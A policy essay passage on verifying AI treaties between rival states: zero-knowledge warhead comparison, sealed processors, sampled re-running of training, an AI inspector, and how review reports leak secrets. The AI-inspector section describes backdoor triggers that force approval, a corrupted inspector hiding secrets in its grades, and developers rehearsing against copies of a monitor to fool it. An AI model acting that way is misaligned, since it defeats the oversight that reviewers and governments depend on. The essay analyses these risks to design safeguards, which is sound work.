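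Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version. They sent neutrons through an object towards detectors containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. An inspection would go like this:

1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead that is very likely to be genuine, for example one taken from a deployed missile. The host presents a second warhead and claims that it is identical.
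2. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles that each detector would show if nothing stood in the beam, say 1,200.
3. In private, the host preloads the detectors with bubbles. If the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles at one position, the host puts 500 in that detector beforehand.
4. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes with which warhead.
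5. Both sides expose the warheads to the beam and count the bubbles. If the warheads match, every detector shows about 1,200, apart from random noise. The inspector could have predicted that number without a warhead in the room, and so learns nothing about the design.

A cheating host could prepare one set of detectors to suit a fake warhead, but the inspector might use that set with the real one, and both counts would then be wrong. With one real warhead and one fake, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round and about a 3% chance of escaping it five times in a row. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because wrong counts form a pattern that may reveal part of the warhead's design.

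Philippe and colleagues used cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They could distinguish an identical arrangement from altered ones using seven detectors, one viewing angle and one neutron energy. They also calculated the odds for an inspection of ten items, nine of them fake. If an ordinary mismatch had a 10% chance of going unnoticed, the host's chance of escaping detection in a single round would be at most 1/10 + (0.1 × 9/10), or 19%.

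The method shows whether two objects are the same. That would be of little use for approving a frontier training run, because an architecture that nobody has trained before has no accepted reference to compare it with. A machine built to evaluate the example dossier would have to receive and process the secret, which raises both fears about information barriers again.

### Sealed processors

The nearest equivalent in computing is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs code the processor's owner cannot read or alter. Suppose the reviewing body wants to use secret questions to test a checkpoint from the example run. The developer will not hand over the weights, and the body will not reveal its questions because the developer could train the model to answer them.

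1. The processor starts a sealed session and encrypts its memory, so the computer's owner cannot read what is inside.
2. As the software loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of each part. Together the fingerprints identify the program that is running.
3. The chip signs these fingerprints with a secret key that never leaves it. The signed message is an attestation, and the chip can send it to people elsewhere, which is why engineers call the procedure remote attestation.
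4. The developer and the body each check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match the program they approved.
5. The developer sends the weights and the body sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the sealed program can open them.
6. The program runs the test and releases a score. A second attestation ties that score to the fingerprints of the weights and the questions.

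Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works roughly this way. They ran an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, a public model, on Amazon's sealed processors and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. Their design also records the score in a public log, so a user can later check that a model on offer is the one that passed.

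The prototype worked but produced only 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the same model on an ordinary AI chip. To fit the model into the sealed memory, the researchers had to store its weights less precisely, and its score on the knowledge test fell from 58.9% to 51.4%. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the AI chip. Most of the difference came from running the model on general-purpose processors, which made it about 22 times as expensive, and sealing roughly doubled that. Schnabl and colleagues expect AI chips with built-in sealing to reduce the overhead to about five times, but they noted in 2025 that such sealing could not yet cover several chips at once, and a trillion-weight model would need many.

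AI companies want the same technology for their own purposes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which a separate key server releases the keys to encrypted weights only to a machine that has proved which code it is running. Anthropic was also exploring whether other parties could run such servers. In a review, the developer and the reviewing body might each hold half of the key, so neither could decrypt the weights alone. Anthropic added that some AI chips did not fully support sealing, and that for now it would depend on data-centre operators for physical security.

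That dependence is a serious weakness between rival states. Researchers with physical access have broken this kind of hardware. If the chips are in A, A's government can work on them for months with its best equipment. If it extracted a signing key, it could issue valid attestations for tests that never took place. MIRI's *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart, who worked there, warns that today's chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from taking a key in this way.

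Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer. If it is an American company and A is the United States, B will suspect that A has a copy of the keys. Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers would help B, because A would have to corrupt all of them to fake a result. But it would also put A's weights at greater risk, since one compromised chip would be enough to leak them.

### Re-running the work

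Sealed processors could test a finished checkpoint, but the body would also want to know whether the developer trained the model as it said. A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes a way to check this without relying on any chip that both sides must trust. It works by repeating small parts of the training in a sealed room:

1. Simple devices called network taps sit on the cables between the developer's chips and fingerprint the data passing through. The body receives only the fingerprints, which commit the developer to what its chips did.
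2. The developer keeps the data.
3. Later, the body chooses some segments of the work at random.
4. The developer loads the data and code for those segments into a small cluster of chips with no outside connection.
5. The cluster checks the data against the fingerprints and repeats the calculations. Only a "match" or "mismatch" leaves the room.
6. The operators wipe the memory while both sides watch.

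The draft assumes that neither A nor B will ever trust the other's chips. Each side would therefore supply its own machines, both sets would do the same work, and an answer would leave the room only if their results matched. B's machines would temporarily hold A's secrets but could not send them anywhere. Sensors would monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and guards of several nationalities would watch the equipment and one another.

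Random selection keeps the work manageable. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the body checks k of them, its chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of the segments is false, the chance that k checks all land on honest segments is (1 − f)^k. With 1% of the segments false and 300 checks, the chance that at least one check lands on a false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, the same as for proving 300 sampled steps.

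If the example run has a million segments, 300 of them make up 0.03% of the work. A sealed cluster of 1,000 similar chips could rerun them in about 15 days, whereas producing cryptographic proofs would occupy all the developer's chips for 53 days.

The formula assumes that the body picks each segment independently and at random, after the developer can no longer change its records. This may be hard to achieve. In the simplest version of the draft's design, the fingerprints do not correspond to whole files, so the body would have to request long stretches of consecutive data. If it took three stretches of 100 segments, and the false segments lay together in one block, the sample would be worth little more than three separate checks, and the chance of detection would fall from 95% to about 3%. The developer could offer labels showing where each file begins and ends, which would let the body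 choose more freely.

The formula also assumes that every false segment fails its check. Large calculations on AI chips do not always give identical results, because the chips may add the same numbers in a different order. The cluster may therefore have to accept small differences, and a careful cheat could try to keep false results within that margin. If a check caught a false segment only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding one, and the body would need about 600 to bring the chance back to 95%.

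Honest developers would sometimes fail the checks as well. If faulty chips or software spoiled one honest segment in a thousand, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. A government that expects false alarms can blame a real violation on a malfunction. The draft therefore asks the two sides to agree in advance on a series of further checks to determine whether a failure was an error or cheating. Each further check might require the developer to reveal a little more.

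Re-running would let reviewers confirm that the architecture in the dossier was the one the developer trained, though not whether it was dangerous. The British staff who examined Huawei's code could not solve a similar problem.

### An AI inspector

A person or a machine must understand the dossier to judge danger. The trusted AI system that Scher and Thiergart suggest could do this in a sealed cluster. Operators would load the system and the dossier, have the system answer questions agreed in advance, and then erase it.

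Unlike a human reviewer, the machine would not retain the developers' secrets after the review. It could therefore do the integrator's job with access to the whole dossier, for example by comparing the practice tasks with the capability forecast.

A and B would struggle to agree on who should train the inspector. The developers able to train a good enough one are mostly in those two countries. If A's developer trained it, B would worry about a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase in the dossier that makes the system approve anything. If B's developer trained it, A would worry that it was built to smuggle secrets out in its answers, and B would be sending its own weights into a building in A. Neutral C probably could not train a comparable system. A and B could start from a model whose weights are public, but nobody can yet rule out a hidden trigger by examining a model's billions of numbers.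 They could also train one together and use the sealed cluster to confirm how they did it, but that would be expensive and the model would soon be out of date.

If two inspectors, one from each side, had to agree before a run could start, B would be protected from a false approval. But B's inspector could block A's runs by finding fault with everything, and would still have read A's secrets.

A developer could also deceive an honest inspector. The developer writes the dossier, so it could include instructions aimed at the AI system or an argument crafted to mislead it. If the developer had a copy of the inspector, it could test thousands of versions of the dossier in private and submit one that passed. The working draft on re-running likewise warns that attackers can rehearse on replicas of a verification system. A developer can't rehearse this way against a human reviewer. The body could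 keep several inspectors and choose one at random on the day, but A would want to examine each of them thoroughly before letting it see the architecture. As with the warhead detector, that examination would also give A its best opportunity to prepare a deception.

The inspector's answers could leak secrets. If it gave each of the dossier's eight items one of three grades, there would be 3^8 = 6,561 possible sets of grades. A corrupted inspector could encode the developer's chip efficiency in its choice of grades, to a tenth of a percentage point, though many of the resulting grades would look strange. Written reasons could carry far more information. A single yes or no for the whole dossier would be much safer, but a developer that was refused would not know what to fix. The sealed cluster could give its reasons only to the developer, which already knows the secrets, but the developer might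 use those reasons to disguise the fault.

The inspector may also be wrong. MIRI observes that in 2026 AI systems are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. If human experts cannot yet reliably judge an unfamiliar model's capabilities, the two governments would have trouble testing whether their AI inspector can.

### Readiness in 2026

| Part | Stage reached | Cost or lead time | Main obstacle between rivals |
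|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead information barrier | Laboratory prototypes | Almost thirty years of research by 2019 | Neither side can rule out hidden functions |
| Sealed processor | On sale; Schnabl and colleagues tested an audit on a small model | About 48 times the ordinary cost in that test, perhaps five times with better chips | The owner can tamper with the hardware |
| Sealed re-computation | A working draft | Target of under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally 1%, and installation in weeks or months | Both sides must guard the same building |
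| AI inspector | A proposal | One to four years, by Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate | Neither side trusts the other's model |

The figures for re-computation are goals, and nobody has yet shown that a system can meet them. Assuming the example developer's half a million chips cost $30,000 each, the goals would allow $150 million to $1.5 billion for monitoring equipment. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed the main parts as unfinished. Engineers still had to design suitable network taps or find existing ones, build small clusters that both sides could guard, and show that recorded traffic can prove what a cluster did.

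Another design puts a small secure processor next to each AI chip to monitor it, inside a case that destroys the chip if opened. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. They expected most of the other methods they reviewed to need years of research. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues were still urging the US government, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, to speed up work on verification between states that distrust each other.

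Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. States that wanted an agreement before the machines were ready could let more inspectors into their data centres. That may be acceptable for the entries in the dossier that inspectors can count, but checking the architecture this way would reveal to people the information that the machine was meant to keep hidden.

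## What would the body's reports reveal to member states?

Even a machine that leaked nothing else would have to report its answer, and state B would receive it as a member of the body. B would learn little about the developer's secrets from a bare "approved", but it would also have little reason to believe that the run was safe. B would want to know why the reviewers approved the run, and an honest explanation might include the unpublished architectural change.

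### Four reports on one run

Suppose the reviewers approve the run in the example dossier. The body could tell member states in four ways:

- A bare answer says only that the developer may start.
- An answer with conditions adds, for example, that the developer must test hacking ability at every checkpoint and first repair a fault in its security.
- A reasoned summary explains in two pages how the reviewers reached their decision.
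- A full technical annex sets out the evidence and calculations.

| Report | Timing | Scale | Capability | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | The run can start now | Large enough to need consent | Reviewers accepted the forecast | Almost nothing |
| Answer with conditions | The repair may delay the start | The same | Reviewers expect some hacking ability | The security plan had a fault |
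| Reasoned summary | Roughly how long the run will last | A range for the computing power | A new design affects the forecast | The risks that worried reviewers most |
| Full technical annex | The dates of all four checkpoints | 500,000 chips and 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP | Expected scores and the unpublished change | Gaps in the tests and weak points in security |

Even a report that gives only the body's decision can reveal something about the developer. If the body refused a run in March and approved it in May, B would learn that the developer had needed about two months to satisfy the reviewers.

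Conditions reveal more. If the body picked three conditions from a standard list of twenty, there would be 1,140 possible combinations, so the choice could carry about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. The body could avoid this by sending the conditions only to the developer. It could also impose all twenty on every developer, but they would then waste time on precautions they did not need.

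A summary that explains its reasoning can help a rival even after heavy redaction. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* drew on METR's redacted November 2026 report on Anthropic, and it still listed three unreleased models and the months in which their training ended. It also reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR was confident this did not come from faster growth in training compute. A competitor could conclude that it should study Anthropic's research methods before buying more chips.

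### How answers add up

Several harmless answers can together reveal a secret. Suppose B has already worked out how many chips the developer will run and for how long. It then asks the body how much of the chips' full capacity the run will use:

1. More than half? No.
2. More than a quarter? Yes.
3. More than three-eighths? Yes.
4. More than seven-sixteenths? No.

B now knows that the developer gets between 37.5% and 43.75% of the chips' maximum output. Each well-chosen question halves the remaining range, so ten questions in total would narrow it to 1/1,024 of the original range, or less than a tenth of a percentage point.

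The body would presumably notice if B asked ten such questions in a row, but ten friendly states could ask one each, and the questions could look routine. One state might ask whether the run needed extra tests because of its size, and another whether it was larger than the developer's previous run. Any limit on questions should therefore cover all states together and count everything the body has already disclosed about the run.

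The body could also answer only in broad categories that it had fixed before anyone applied, so that asking again would produce the same answer. The categories would have to stay the same in every report. If one report put a training run between 1 and 2 × 10^27 operations and another put it between 1.6 and 3 × 10^27, a member state could combine them and narrow the range to between 1.6 and 2 × 10^27.

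Totals can leak information in a similar way. Suppose the body announces that it approved training runs totaling 3 × 10^27 operations in one quarter, for one developer in state A and one in state B. If B's developer was approved for 1.3 × 10^27, it can subtract that from the total and learn that A's developer was approved for 1.7 × 10^27. The body should not publish totals for so few applicants.

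Fixed reporting dates would hide exactly when a run begins. If the body told each developer its decision privately and informed member states once a quarter, B would know the approval date only to within three months. But a run of 100 days could be almost over before B heard of it, leaving B little time to object. Monthly reports would be a reasonable compromise, since they would still blur the date but give B most of the run to raise concerns.

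### What nuclear and chemical inspectors report

The IAEA gives its member states conclusions and some statistics, but keeps most of the evidence confidential. Even under its 1968 rules, it can publish more than summarised lists only if every state directly concerned agrees.

Each year the Agency publishes a statement of its overall conclusions. A longer Safeguards Implementation Report for the Board describes the inspections, the problems inspectors met and the cost of the work. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), published by FDD, a Washington research institute, compares the reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015 and finds that they contained less and less information about whether inspectors had achieved their aims.

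The 2000 report assessed inspections against two goals. Inspectors met the quantity goal at a plant if they had done enough checks to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material over the period, usually a year. They met the timeliness goal if they had checked often enough to notice a sudden diversion. A missed goal meant only that inspectors had not done everything they planned, not that material had disappeared.

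In 2000 inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities that held material usable in a weapon without further enrichment, and at six of the nine enrichment plants. The report analysed the reasons for each failure but did not name the facility or the country.

By 2010 the report had dropped that analysis and merged the two goals into one figure, and the 2015 report gave no figures for success. For enrichment plants in states without an Additional Protocol in force, the 2010 report listed 433 person-days of inspection and showed that inspectors had met their objectives at six of the eight plants they evaluated. The 2015 report listed 1,707 person-days at eleven plants, so readers could see that inspectors had worked about four times as much but not whether they had done enough.

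FDD accepts that some of the changes came from new inspection methods. It objects that the Agency still sets minimum goals for each plant and state but no longer reports whether inspectors meet them, which makes it hard to judge how the problems in the report affect its conclusions. An AI reviewing body could easily make the same mistake. If it told B that twelve reviewers had spent nine weeks on the dossier, B would know how much work went into the review but not whether the reviewers had answered their questions.

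Leaving out names would protect AI developers less well than it protected nuclear plants. In 2000 the IAEA had 182 power reactors under safeguards, so a reader of its reports could rarely tell which one had caused a problem. But it had only four reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and a government that knew of trouble at one of them could probably guess which had missed its goal. A body that handled five frontier applications a year would always have so few that a government with similar knowledge could probably guess which developer a report described.

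The OPCW lets its members judge more for themselves. A government can compare other states' declarations with its own intelligence, and may notice something inspectors missed. An AI treaty could copy this without giving B the dossier. Each applicant could file a short declaration for all member states, with the developer's name, the data centre's location and a broad category of computing power. Satellites would probably reveal the location anyway.

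### The dispute over publication in 2026

AI companies and their outside evaluators have been arguing over the same problem. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls it a "mutual privacy problem", meaning that each side needs information the other wants to keep private. A reviewing body would have secrets too, including its test questions. If its report named the exact questions that one model had failed, the next developer could train its model to answer them.

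Evaluators have accepted strict limits on what they can disclose. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's pre-release tests of gpt-oss-120b for dangerous abilities under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish. For its study of four companies in early 2026, METR no longer needed approval for the public report. But any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR pointed out redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. That summer, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA reports that the terms did not let them independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

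In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

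Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

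The account of the talks comes from anonymous sources, but Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Neither company denied wanting some control, but both disagreed with Reuters' sources about how much they wanted.

Under the terms Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October, the company cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. Reuters reported that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and that METR may publicly question them as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

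METR's November report came from a separate project with broader terms, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

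Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This argument deserves weight because it does not depend on Anthropic's profits, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot test it without seeing the evidence.

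OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research allows similar redactions. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the gap affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI replied to critics of the programme that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

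The rule on conversations would be dangerous in an international review. If an engineer told a reviewer that managers had lowered the capability forecast before submitting it, the developer could refuse to confirm this, and the reviewers could then report only that they had been unable to publish something. Reviewers should be able to use unconfirmed statements like the engineer's in their decision, even if they leave them out of the report.

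METR's right to complain publicly is effective because Anthropic cares what customers, investors and legislators think. The same right would be weaker between rival states. If state B complained that state A's developer had redacted too much, A could answer that B only wanted the secrets, and other governments could not tell who was right.

### Who should get the reasons?

The body could write a different report for each audience. Every member state would get the decision, the category of computing power, and the list of questions reviewers had to answer. Member states would also learn whether the reviewers had received complete access and whether anyone dissented. The developer would get the full reasons, since it already knows the secrets. The technical annex would stay on the developer's premises.

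A restricted summary for governments is harder to justify. If forty governments received one and each had a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance that none of them leaked it would be only about 13%. B would also be one of the forty, so it would receive the summary directly. A better option would be to let the neutral expert whom B had nominated to the review team read the full reasons and tell B only whether they supported the decision.

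Separate public and private versions of a report can also give different impressions. Anthropic reported publicly in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been true, but it would also have been true if the figure had been 1.5.

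Somebody who has read the full version should therefore check the short version. METR did something like this for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. The evidence for the review included five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Someone with only the public version could have criticised the survey but could not have known whether the withheld passages gave the conclusion enough support.

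The same outsider could settle disputes over redactions. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what it planned to remove from a report about the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) asked four questions:

1. What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Did METR agree with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public?
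3. Did the redactions strike a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's?
4. Did any of them matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

METR thought the redactions were reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one in place. It recommended summarising some of the removed information about how much the newer models could differ in ability from older ones. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute (which counts better training methods as well as more computation) used to train Claude Opus 4. The public did not see the estimate but learned that METR had taken it into account.

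This would work well for the example dossier. Suppose the reviewers' draft says that the unpublished change doubles what the developer gets from each chip, so the forecast may be too low. The developer wants to delete the whole sentence. A neutral arbiter could keep the first half secret but require the reviewers to publish the second, so that B learns the forecast may be too low.

The arbiter must not depend on the developer. METR's staff acknowledged that their need for good relations with companies affected which redactions they resisted in their study of the four companies. The body should appoint and pay the arbiter, and set a deadline of a week or two so that neither side could delay a decision by arguing over its wording. Each arbiter would be one more person who knew the secret, so the same one should handle all disputes about a given dossier.

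### A duty to warn

The body should sometimes disclose a secret even if the developer or the arbiter objects. The IAEA's 1968 rules require a state to tell the Agency without delay about an unusual incident in which nuclear material is, or might be, lost or damaged. An AI treaty could require developers to report comparable incidents, such as the theft of model weights, and require the body to pass on the warning if the incident endangers people in other countries.

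The *Tentative Draft* lets its Director-General disclose more than usual when this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. That allows a quick decision, but it gives great discretion to one official, whom governments can pressure, as the dismissal of the OPCW's Director-General showed. The threshold is also so high that it would exclude a model that could shut down hospitals in several countries, even though those countries would need to know about it.

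The treaty could instead list the events that require a warning, such as theft of the weights, continued training after a test result that should have stopped the run, or a checkpoint with an ability that threatened people outside A. The three neutral readers could decide within a day, by majority, whether one of these events had happened. This would keep B's nominee from forcing a disclosure alone and A's nominee from preventing one.

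A warning should describe the danger and what governments can do about it, without explaining how the developer built the model. Suppose the second checkpoint can break into a common type of hospital server. Hospitals need to know which software to repair, but they don't need to know the model's architecture. B would still learn what A's model can do and which software was vulnerable in hospitals that were slow to repair it. The body could reduce the risk to hospitals by telling the software's maker first and the member states once a repair was ready.

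If someone had already stolen the checkpoint, waiting would mostly help the thief. The body should then warn every member state immediately, even though B would learn that the developer's security had failed.
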